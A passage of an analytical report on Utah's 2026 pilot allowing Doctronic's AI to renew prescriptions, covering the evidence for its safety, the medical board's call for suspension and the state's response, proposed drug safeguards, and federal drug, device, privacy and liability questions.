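In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies of the pilot later that year. Nonalgorithmic's November article mentions no such studies.

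### The study of 500 urgent-care visits

Before the pilot, the main evidence for Doctronic's system was the study of 500 telehealth urgent-care visits that the company had cited in its application. *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah* (Mole, 2026) reported that the AI's diagnoses matched the clinicians' in 81% of cases. The treatment plans matched in 99.2%, according to Deseret News (2026), which noted that Doctronic had shared the data with Utah's regulators. The study had not been independently reviewed when the pilot began or when The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote about it six months later.

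These results persuaded Doctronic's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed the Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. But renewing a prescription is a different task from urgent care, where the clinician has to work out what is causing a new complaint, such as a sore throat or a rash. For a renewal, someone has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the task is to check whether anything has changed since then. The patient's kidney function may have declined, another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the old one, or the drug may have stopped working. A system could do well in urgent care and still miss these changes, especially when the evidence for them is in a medical record it cannot see.

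The study also seems to have used a loose standard for matching treatment plans. The plans matched in about 496 of the 500 cases but the diagnoses in only about 405, so in at least 91 cases the AI's plan counted as a match even though its diagnosis did not. That can be reasonable, since several minor infections call for the same rest and fluids. But the safety of a renewal often depends on details such as the dose, and a loose standard could hide errors in them.

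The study also did not measure what happened to patients. Agreement with the clinician is a good result only if the clinician was right, and when the two disagreed, the difference may have been harmless or the AI may have made the better decision.

The problem extends beyond Doctronic, according to Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group. In a letter to the AI office on 13 May, it complained that in several recent cases the published support for medical AI had come from simulations, companies' own preprints or comparisons made in quite different settings. The group found little independent evidence on renewals for chronic conditions. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah was mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith" and should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

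A partial answer to Bressman is that nobody could have measured how an AI handles real renewal requests without letting it handle some, and phase one, with a physician approving each order, is a reasonably safe way to do it. But Doctronic could also have run the AI on a clinic's past renewal requests and compared its decisions with what later happened to the patients. That would not have required relief from the licensing rules, because the AI would not have authorised anything.

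### How much can a clean record prove?

Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic has claimed there were no adverse events. Even if that is right, the pilot is too small to rule out rare but serious harm.

If each renewal has the same probability *p* of causing serious harm, the probability that *n* renewals cause none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* renewals would pass without serious harm less than one time in 20, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

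| Renewals with no serious harm | 95% upper bound | Serious harms per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (the original phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 600 (slightly more than the AI completed by September 2026) | 0.5% | 500 |
| 1,250 (the original phases one and two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 2,250 (250 in each of nine drug classes) | 0.13% | 133 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate could be far lower than this upper bound, but the pilot is too small to show whether the system is excellent or mediocre. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing none in 1,250 renewals. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without serious harm. At the pace of the first nine months, the AI would need more than 37 years to complete that many, and Doctronic's original contract can last at most two years.

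The calculation also makes some assumptions that favour the pilot. One is that somebody notices every injury, but Doctronic has to report only the harms it learns of. If the company learned of only half the serious harms, the upper bound would double, to 2.4% for 250 renewals and 0.48% for 1,250.

Another assumption is that all renewals carry the same risk. A wrong decision about apixaban, a blood thinner, can lead to severe bleeding, while one about loratadine, an allergy drug, is unlikely to hurt anyone. A thousand safe renewals of allergy drugs would be almost no evidence that renewals of blood thinners are safe. The office's switch to counting each group of drugs separately helps, because it stops popular, low-risk drugs from qualifying the others for phase two. But each group then has only its own 250 prescriptions as evidence, and the upper bound for each is 1.2%.

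The software also has to stay the same, whereas the agreement allows regular updates.

The absence of injuries in phase one might reflect good software or good supervision, because a physician could have stopped any dangerous renewal. A period without harm would begin to count as evidence about the AI alone only in phase two, when its orders go straight to the pharmacy.

The disputed cases are therefore the most informative part of the pilot. Cases that neither physician supported seem to make up 2 or 3% of the renewals the AI recommends, so a few hundred reviews are enough to estimate their frequency and see what they have in common. The state could then limit how often they occur, much as it set numeric pass marks in its later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs. The pilot is large enough to test whether the AI meets such a limit, though meeting it would not prove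 that serious harm is rare.

### The missing comparison group

Clinicians also sometimes renew drugs they should have stopped. The state would need to know how often this happens before it could judge whether the AI is safer or more dangerous than the usual process, but the pilot has no comparison group of similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tried to fill the gap by describing how other renewals work. It noted that telehealth companies have for years renewed drugs for patients whose earlier records they cannot see. In Utah, a pharmacist may also use the pharmacy's own records to give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. The refill can be a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed. The office concluded that the AI would have about as much information as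 several existing services.

This is a fair point about information, but it does not show that the results are equally good. The office acknowledged that the other settings have advantages the AI lacks. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may remember their history, and an emergency physician can examine them. The office also conceded that there are limited precise national data on how carefully clinicians review each renewal. The existing services might be safe despite their sparse records, or they might be causing uncounted harm.

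Patients also chose to use Doctronic, which makes even a comparison with Utah's general population unreliable. People who are comfortable online may be younger and healthier than the average patient with a chronic disease, which would make the AI look safer than it is. The service may instead attract people who have no regular doctor and whose conditions have gone unchecked, which would make it look less safe. The office cited this unknown self-selection as one reason it could not yet describe the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals with confidence.

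A randomised trial would deal with this. Clinics could assign patients whose prescriptions were about to expire either to the AI or to the usual process, then compare injuries, hospital visits and missed doses. If ordinary renewals caused serious harm in 1 case per 1,000 (an invented figure), the trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that the AI had doubled the rate.

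A cheaper option would be to have reviewers grade a mix of decisions by the AI and by ordinary clinicians, without knowing which were which. A few hundred cases would be enough for a useful comparison of quality, but not of injuries. Utah's current method can't provide that comparison because Doctronic's physicians grade decisions they know to be the AI's.

### Evidence of benefits

The state justified the pilot largely by its expected benefits. In its January news release, the Utah Department of Commerce said it hoped to show that AI could help patients keep taking their drugs, prevent avoidable hospital visits and reduce spending. There is little evidence yet of whether it does. About three months after the launch, the AI office had no evidence it considered robust and had postponed most of the measurements.

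People praised the service for working in several languages and at any hour, for answering immediately, and in some cases for taking a more thorough medical history. Some pharmacists found it convenient when a patient's prescription needed a new authorisation. These anecdotes describe plausible advantages, but they do not show that patients' health improved.

Better access could benefit patients. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. People in that position may go without their drug if they can't renew it through AI. But to judge that benefit, the state would need to know how many of Doctronic's users are in that position and how many could have messaged their usual clinic and had the renewal the next day.

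The case for better adherence, meaning that patients take their drugs as prescribed, also depends on that difference. The office cites published estimates that link poor adherence to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, which would be roughly 37,500 of the deaths. But his examples of friction include patients who cannot afford their medicine, and a faster renewal does not help them. Others forget their tablets or stop because of side effects. Faster renewals could therefore prevent only some of those deaths, and nobody has measured how many in the pilot.

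Pavelle also said that repeat use was "off the charts", with many people returning almost at once to renew a second or third drug. This is good evidence that they found the service convenient, but weaker evidence that it improved adherence, because they might have renewed the same drugs elsewhere. Dispensing records could help answer that question, and Doctronic already consults a national database of them. Researchers often measure adherence as the share of days on which a patient had a supply of the drug. Comparing users' supplies before and after they joined, and with those of similar patients who did not join, would show whether the service had closed any gaps in supply.

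There is even less evidence on cost. A patient who pays $4 instead of the price of an office visit saves money, but the pilot does not yet save physicians work, because at least one physician reviews every case in phase one. Doctronic presumably pays for that review. Whether AI renewals are cheaper overall depends on how much review they still need once the AI works alone, and on the cost of treating any patients it harms.

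## Why did the medical board ask for a suspension, and what changed?

On 20 April 2026, while a physician was still approving every renewal, 11 of the 14 members of the medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day, but by mid-June it had removed a drug from the formulary, proposed stricter rules for several others and asked the board to help assess new pilots.

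### The board's letter

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained first about the process. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and they wanted people with medical training to review every proposal before launch. They wrote that the state had let "AI or other financial motivations" override that obligation. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, speaking personally, told the Associated Press that members found out from the news and that the message to them was in effect "no, you don't have a say in it". Doctronic's application had presented the pilot as a chance for the medical board to learn from experience and write suitable policies, which makes the state's failure to consult the board harder to explain.

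The members' second complaint was that every renewal requires a new assessment, in which a clinician looks for side effects, new drug interactions and reasons to stop the drug, adjusts the dose and confirms that the treatment still works. Without one, a patient could stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

Doctronic had argued nearly the opposite in the application published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. It said that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or by working through a standard set of questions, so routine renewals deserve lighter regulation. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the board described what a renewal ought to involve and the company described what often happens. The AI also has to ask about most of the things on the board's list, though whether it can get reliable answers is a harder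 question.

All 11 signatories were clinicians, eight of them physicians and three physician assistants. The members who did not sign were physician Spencer Pierson and the board's two public members, Grant Madsen and Rachel MacKay.

The Associated Press article dates the letter to March, but the letter is dated April. On 19 March, Zachary Boyd, the AI office's director, came to a board meeting where the Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) had put Doctronic on the agenda. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day list eight members as absent, including seven of the 11 who later signed the letter. One of the seven, William Hamilton, is also recorded as proposing a motion, so the attendance list may be wrong about him. Even so, about half the signatories probably did not hear Boyd explain the safeguards in person.

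### The state's reply

Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the head of the licensing division, answered on 21 April in a letter from the Utah Department of Commerce. On the lack of consultation, they wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested numerous changes, many of which the state adopted. They did not claim that the board had been among the reviewers. They promised to involve the board more in future but pointed out that its role is advisory, which means it can recommend a suspension but cannot order one.

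They refused to suspend the pilot mainly because it was still in phase one. A physician was approving each renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so they considered the pilot to be "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also cited the AI's medical questions, its escalation rules, the ban on controlled substances and the requirement that patients see a physician at regular intervals. The office could still change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

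This reasonably addressed the immediate risk but addressed the board's broader objection less well, because advance approval ends after phase one and the reviewing physicians see only what the AI has collected.

Boyd and Steinagel rejected the charge about money, writing that the state had no interest in any company's financial success. In a footnote, they also objected to how the board had acted, saying that such letters should come only out of public meetings and that doing business elsewhere sidesteps the intent of Utah's Open and Public Meetings Act. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) covered the refusal a week later. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Axios that the company was "participating in the process as designed", with physicians involved throughout.

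The board fixed the procedural problem at its next meeting. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 May, a state lawyer went over the act and its exception for emergencies, and the board then voted unanimously to ratify the letter. Madsen and MacKay were present and later explained why they had not signed, but the minutes omit their reasons. The board also voted to meet separately with the AI office on how to regulate the pilots.

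### What pharmacy records leave out

At the May meeting, Smith warned that an AI's conclusions can be only as good as the information it receives, and that patients sometimes leave out part of their medical history, deliberately or not. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had examined this problem two weeks earlier, in its memorandum of 6 May, when it considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's electronic health record from an in-person provider.

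The office called the Surescripts data that the AI consults a "fill record" and a full health record a "clinical narrative". If Ellen, the invented patient on lisinopril, had developed kidney disease since her last prescription, her health record would show declining kidney function, while Surescripts might show only that she collected her tablets on time. A health record could also show that a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, or that a patient taking a drug that can harm a fetus has become pregnant. It may include a doctor's suspicion that the patient is skipping doses or passing the drug to someone else, which the patient is unlikely to volunteer.

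The office then argued that many clinicians who renew prescriptions lack this information too. By 2021, about 96% of non-federal acute care hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified electronic records, but their systems often failed to exchange data. Emergency clinicians may have only Surescripts data and what the patient tells them. Most states also let pharmacists give emergency refills from dispensing records when they cannot reach the prescriber, although Arizona and Oklahoma allow this only during a declared emergency.

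Requiring full records would therefore hold Doctronic to a higher standard than some existing services, though the standard for those services may be too low. The office cited research linking emergency departments' reliance on such limited sources to prescription discrepancies, particularly for patients on many drugs. It conceded that the comparison with existing services was "not a complete defense" of Doctronic's model.

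### Three options on access to records

The office considered three policies:

- **Option A, a hard requirement.** The AI could renew a drug only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record through a recognised exchange network, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician. After that appointment, Doctronic would keep its own record for the patient.
- **Option B, a soft requirement.** On the patient's first or second visit to the platform, Doctronic would have to recommend sharing the record or booking the free appointment. Patients could decline both and still get a renewal, but Doctronic would record their reasons.
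- **Option C, no change.** The pilot would continue on its existing terms.

The office chose Option B. It judged that Option A would add little safety, because the formulary already excluded the drugs for which a full record mattered most and physicians were reviewing every renewal. It also considered the AI's information comparable to that of several existing services. It valued the data the pilot could produce, including patients' reasons for refusing, which might show why medical records so often aren't transferred between providers.

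Another concern was that Option A would shut out people without a regular doctor, who may have the most to gain. National estimates of their share of adults range from 9.7% to about 25%. But a patient with no earlier record could still qualify by accepting the free appointment, so the rule would exclude only those who refused it. The appointment would inconvenience patients and cost Doctronic money, but it would also let a clinician order missing tests.

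The office's reliance on physician review is also time-limited. The case for Option A strengthens once a group of drugs moves to phase two, but the office did not propose revisiting the choice then.

### Proposed rules for riskier drugs

Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had also raised concerns about particular drugs on the formulary. After consulting clinical experts, the office proposed the following safeguards.

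| Drugs | Main concern | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heart rhythms | The drug can itself cause dangerous rhythms | Remove it and, by the same reasoning, similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Serious bleeding | Ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and surgery before each renewal, and escalate after any "yes"; require current laboratory results; limit the first supply to 30 days; require a physician visit at about day 90 and physician review twice a year after that |
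| Prednisone and other corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation | High blood sugar, bone loss and suppressed adrenal glands | Bar the AI from renewing short courses with a tapering dose; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | Disturbed levels of sodium or potassium | Require a basic blood panel on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

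The rules for blood thinners address a danger that Smith described to the Associated Press. A patient who develops a stomach ulcer can bleed internally on a drug that was safe when it was prescribed, and Smith said patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. The AI's questions could catch bleeding if the patient has noticed black stools or unusual bruising. They are less likely to catch slow, unnoticed bleeding, so the physician visits and laboratory tests are also important.

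The office's proposals leave out some drugs on Doctronic's formulary that are similar to the ones they name. They omit ticagrelor, which prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel, and hydrochlorothiazide, a close relative of chlorthalidone that the formulary lists both alone and in combination products. Chlorthalidone is more likely to lower potassium, which may justify stricter rules, but hydrochlorothiazide can lower it too.

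The office had the power to impose all of these safeguards. Its contract lets the director amend Doctronic's safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division, and requires the company to follow any additional safeguards the office prescribes.

### Did the formulary already exclude drugs that need laboratory tests?

The argument for Option B depends heavily on the office's claim that the formulary excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum, the office proposed lab requirements for four drugs that were on the formulary. It would withhold renewals of three blood thinners unless current lab results were on file, and it would require a blood panel for chlorthalidone.

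The claim makes sense only if "routine laboratory monitoring" means frequent blood tests to set the dose, like those used for warfarin, an older blood thinner that is not on the formulary. Apixaban does not require such tests, but clinicians still check patients' kidney function periodically because a decline can make the usual dose unsafe.

This distinction makes the description of the formulary defensible but weakens the argument against Option A. Health records contain the results of occasional kidney tests, which Surescripts does not reliably provide. The same is true of the tests relevant to metformin, statins and levothyroxine, which are also on the formulary. The office therefore had not shown that full records would add little for the drugs that remained.

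Its own proposal for the three blood thinners comes close to Option A. Patients who declined to share their records would have to supply recent test results another way or go without the AI renewal.

### Objections from other physicians

The American Medical Association had objected within days of the pilot's announcement. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Nolan (*As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, 2026) that medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability", and that physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions. He also argued that even a low error rate could cause real harm at scale.

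Margaret Busse, the head of Utah's Department of Commerce, replied that the trial was meant to find low-risk tasks where AI could cut costs and improve access. Doctronic pointed to its urgent-care study, in which the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' plans 99.2% of the time, and to malpractice insurance covering the AI. Its founders expected that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in the first year.

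Busse's answer gives a reason to run a trial, but Whyte's concern about scale still matters if the service grows. In the pilot's published results, neither reviewing physician supported about 2 or 3% of the renewals the AI recommended. At that rate, if it issued 10,000 renewals a year, it would send pharmacies 200 to 300 orders that two physicians would have stopped. Many of those orders might do no harm, and clinicians working alone make mistakes too, but the number is large enough to justify checking what happens to those patients.

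Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania physician who thought Utah should have required data on renewals before launch, does not oppose AI prescribing in principle. He told the Associated Press that the state was "giving something that is not human a medical license", and that AI should therefore meet standards comparable to doctors' years of training and testing. He compared the current approach to American medicine in the early 20th century, before the profession agreed on national benchmarks for training and licensing.

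Boyd replied in the same article that the AI had so far been too cautious, often sending uncontroversial decisions to doctors, and that the state had removed several drugs in response to safety concerns. In the May memorandum, the office argued that the pilot would help provide the missing evidence. But that does not explain why, for example, the state proposed the bleeding questions only after the launch. The dangers of blood thinners were well known, and clinicians could have seen the need for such questions without data from the pilot.

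Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes the use of AI, attributed the opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. Physicians do have a financial interest in who may prescribe, and neither of the board's public members signed its letter, though they took part in the meeting that unanimously ratified it. The financial interest does not make the physicians' clinical claims wrong, and the AI office accepted some of them.

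More groups took the board's side over the summer. In May, Public Citizen had supported the board's call for a suspension. On 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians, related specialists and medical students, joined its Utah chapter in urging the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. On 30 July, Public Citizen (2026) released a letter in which 11 organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to encourage boards across the country to oppose AI renewals until reviewers had examined their legality and safety.

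In its application, Doctronic had presented the pilot as a response to the federation's call for collaboration on AI. But at a meeting in June, a federation representative told Utah's board that the federation's guidance treated AI as a tool to assist clinicians. The federation had not written any guidance for AI that acts autonomously.

### The working group and the advisory group

That meeting, on 18 June, was the joint discussion the board had voted for in May. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show broad interest in closer medical review but less agreement on its purpose. Mark Sendak, a physician who runs the company Vega Health, wanted front-line clinicians to take part and thought a sandbox could help balance the regulatory issues. Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association said AI should not replace care and suggested setting guidelines for what it can do now,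 then slowly extending its use. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the state had begun by asking "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this".

The board discussed creating a working group, and a licensing official asked for names of willing members, but the minutes record no vote. The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) for 16 July listed the group. By September, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) had scheduled an "AI Working Group Update", and the AI office now says it presents clinical proposals to the group.

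According to the slide deck *AI in Clinical Medicine*, the planned group would examine what a proposed AI may do, the evidence that it is competent, and the plans for oversight and monitoring. The group would also study wider gaps, such as the lack of a standard way to report errors that nearly caused harm. It would send its recommendations to the medical board, which itself only advises the state. The group could therefore raise medical criticisms before a pilot launched, but could not veto the pilot.

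The AI office has a separate Healthcare AI Advisory Group. The State of Utah slides for the June meeting list 12 of its members, including five physicians, a pharmacist, a physician assistant, a state lawmaker and a partner in an investment firm. None of the 12 sits on the medical board. The advisory group offers a wider range of expertise than the working group, but the licensing board has a more direct role in the working group. In July, the Associated Press reported that a five-member panel of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the Doctronic pilot, so the physicians on both groups seem to have advised on the pilot rather than run it.

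### Which changes took effect?

The clearest changes are the removals of flecainide and butalbital, which the AI office has confirmed. The June slides mention only one removal, while in July the Associated Press reported several.

The slides also list "improved" requirements on health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot, which suggests that the office adopted Option B or something close to it. They also mention a "clarification of process on certain drugs" but don't name the drugs or describe the process, so the change could be anything from extra bleeding questions to the full schedule of tests and physician visits. The office also reported changes to Doctronic's terms on liability and the start of outside validation of its data.

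The state did not grant the suspension the board had asked for and continued to expand the programme. In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

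## Which laws can Utah not set aside?

An agreement with Utah can relax only Utah's own rules. Doctronic still has to obey federal law, and patients it injures can still sue. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to obtain any federal permits it needs and show them to the office on request. The main terms do not name any such permit, and several legal scholars question whether the pilot complies with federal drug and medical device law.

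### The federal rule on prescriptions

Section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers drugs that are unsafe to use without professional supervision. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, a pharmacy may dispense such a drug in only three ways:

- on a written prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug"
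- on an oral prescription from such a practitioner, which the pharmacist promptly writes down and files
- as a refill that the prescriber authorised, either in the original prescription or later by an oral order.

Dispensing the drug in any other way makes it "misbranded", a term that covers much more than faulty labels. Misbranding can bring civil or criminal penalties, as Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, and colleagues noted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026. gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* excerpts their article. Because the violation is the dispensing itself, the pharmacy is at risk as well as Doctronic, and Utah's licensing division cannot protect either from federal prosecution.

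The refill route does not help a patient like Ellen, who has no refills left. The AI's renewal therefore has to count as a new prescription from a practitioner licensed by law.

States issue medical licences, so Utah has considerable say over who is a licensed practitioner. But it has not licensed Doctronic's software. The licensing division's promise not to punish the company for unlicensed practice would be pointless if the software had a licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says in its FAQ that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession".

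Gerke and her colleagues went further, writing that federal law would pre-empt, or override, state law even if Utah did allow AI to prescribe without a licensed supervisor. They described the pilot's compliance with section 503(b) as unclear but did not call the pilot illegal.

### Whose prescription is it?

Utah's better argument is that the prescriber is a physician and the software only helps. According to the office's FAQ, every order goes out under a physician's licence and National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies a clinician on prescriptions and bills. The office says a physician approves every refill, directly or through a protocol physicians set for the AI.

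This is plainly true in phase one, when a physician approves each renewal. From phase two onwards, the argument depends on the protocol. Clinics already do something similar when a nurse renews prescriptions under a doctor's standing order. The doctor has not seen the request but has decided in advance which patients qualify.

Doctronic's AI seems to have more discretion than a nurse who follows a standing order, and the nurse has a licence. The AI questions the patient, interprets the answers and decides whether the case is too complex. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) wrote that Doctronic, through its AI, was "as a functional matter, exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. That position is good for injured patients, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software merely carries out a physician's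 decision.

Emergency refills suggest that federal officials do not always read section 503(b) literally. It has no exception for emergencies, yet most states allow such refills. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the pharmacist as a practitioner authorised by state law. That reading would leave states a lot of freedom, but it would help a state that had licensed software more than one that had only agreed not to prosecute the software's maker.

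### When is software a medical device?

The same federal act regulates medical devices, which include software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, and the agency explained how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance dates from 29 January, about three weeks after Utah announced the pilot. Software has to meet all four of these conditions to escape regulation as a device:

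| Condition | How Doctronic's AI compares |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings | Probably meets it, since it reads the text on a label and does not examine the body |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines | Meets it |
| It supports a health care professional or makes recommendations to one | Fails it when the AI sends orders straight to the pharmacy; doubtful in phase one |
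| It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software | Fails it when nobody reviews the order beforehand; in phase one, depends on what the physician can see |

The third condition is the hardest for Doctronic to meet. In the FDA's view, software is a device if it makes recommendations to patients or caregivers, issues a specific treatment directive, or is meant to replace a professional's judgment. An order for 90 days of lisinopril is a specific treatment directive. The agency makes an allowance for tools that offer only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but it still expects a professional to consider the output.

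Doctronic could argue that its AI is only a decision-support tool in phase one, when a physician makes the final decision. Even then, the patient deals directly with the software, and the company designed it to work alone later. The FDA also worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. In the pilot's early months, the first physician hesitated over 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, which is some evidence that physician review in Utah did not mean approving its recommendations automatically.

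Even if the AI is a device, the pilot is not automatically illegal. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements against some software it considers low-risk. Unless the FDA makes that choice for Doctronic's AI or another exemption applies, the company would generally need the agency's permission before putting the AI on the market.

### Medical practice or medical product?

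Doctronic's executives consider its AI to be part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Utah takes the same position, University of Pennsylvania physician Eric Bressman reported in *Health Affairs Forefront*.

Their argument rests on a real division of labour. The FDA decides whether lisinopril may be sold, but it does not tell Ellen's doctor whether to renew it. If that decision is part of medical practice when a doctor makes it, Doctronic can say the same when software makes it. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, quotes a description of the system that fits this view. The description says the AI's assessment "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow".

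But a product can do a doctor's work and still be a device, because the definition depends on the product's purpose, and treating disease is one of the purposes it covers. Doctronic's reading would also have the odd result that software with less human supervision would face fewer federal checks. A program that suggested renewals to a physician would have to meet the four conditions in the Cures Act, while one that removed the physician would escape federal review.

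Bressman (2026) concluded in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that Doctronic's use of AI meets the definition of a device under FDA guidance. Gerke and her colleagues were slightly more cautious, writing that the system "should probably be considered a device".

Bressman also thinks device regulation suits this technology badly. The FDA built its process around hardware and narrow programs, such as one that reads CT scans, whose performance it can measure on a fixed set of tasks. A generative model can interpret lab results, advise on doses and counsel patients, which makes it more like a practitioner. He would prefer a national licensing system for AI, with continued monitoring once a system is in use. His argument is persuasive for general-purpose medical AI but weaker for renewals, because the task is narrow enough that the FDA could test a renewal system on a defined set of cases.

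### The FDA's position

The FDA has not publicly ruled on whether Doctronic's AI is a device. In July, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, that it was "committed to encouraging medical innovation", and that safety remained central to its decisions. The article described the agency's approach as hands-off, at least under the current administration.

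It is also unclear whether Doctronic has asked the FDA for permission. Bressman wrote in April that the company said it had not communicated with the agency but might do so soon. Three months later, its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought authorisation. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," said co-founder Adam Oskowitz. His answer is surprising because Doctronic's contract requires it to obtain every federal permission it needs.

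Gerke and her colleagues predicted that "nothing will happen" unless the FDA acts against Doctronic, and Public Citizen quoted this prediction when it called for the pilot to be suspended. Patients and advocacy groups cannot enforce the federal act themselves, so the FDA can let the pilot continue by doing nothing. But a later administration could still decide that the AI had been an unauthorised device all along, and Utah's agreement would be no defence.

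The AI office responds that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction and that it coordinates with federal partners. That may be true, but it does not establish that Doctronic complies with federal law. The same question applies to Utah's later pilots. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Gerke raised it again about Nolla Health, whose AI can issue first prescriptions for acne treatments.

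### The Healthy Technology Act

Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by changing section 503(b). Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced a bill to do so, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), on 7 January 2025, a year before Utah announced the pilot. Its stated purpose is "to clarify" that AI can qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs.

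According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, an AI could prescribe only if a state statute authorised it to do so and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it as a device, through either its ordinary review procedures or its emergency powers. The bill would therefore treat AI prescribing as both medical practice and a medical product.

Doctronic might not qualify even if the bill passed. It has not announced any FDA authorisation. Utah's statute lets officials sign agreements with individual companies but does not itself allow AI to prescribe, and a court would have to decide whether such an agreement was enough.

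Bressman argued that the bill's existence shows the law is unsettled at best, since Congress would not need to pass it if AI could already prescribe. Doctronic could point to the word "clarify" and reply that a bill can confirm what the law already allows. Neither inference is strong, because a bill that Congress has not passed is little evidence of what existing law means.

The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and PolicySoup still lists it there. If lawmakers don't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

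### Health privacy

Utah cannot waive federal privacy law either. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires health care providers, and the contractors that handle data for them, to protect patients' information and generally to use no more of it than they need. Under its contract with Utah, Doctronic must also follow data security policies written for government bodies.

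Doctronic publicly promised not to use patient data to train future AI models, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. This appears to conflict with Schedule B of the agreement, which provides for using clinical outcomes to train the AI. The two are compatible if Doctronic uses only outcomes that it cannot trace to individual patients and does not count those as patient data, but it would need to make that clear to users.

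### The right to sue and the terms of service

The contract leaves patients free to sue Doctronic. It also requires the company to cover the losses and expenses of the AI office, the licensing division and their staff if anyone sues them over the pilot. This indemnity protects taxpayers as long as the company can pay, but it does not compensate injured patients or cover the pharmacists who dispense the drugs.

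The contract also left a gap. It preserved patients' rights against Doctronic without expressly preventing the company from asking patients to sign those rights away, and Doctronic's terms of service did just that. According to the office's May memorandum, section 8.2 of the terms included the following:

- Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".
- Using the service does not create a doctor–patient relationship.
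- Doctronic is not liable for harm from delayed care or from misinterpreting what the platform produces.
- Damages for each claim cannot exceed $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater.

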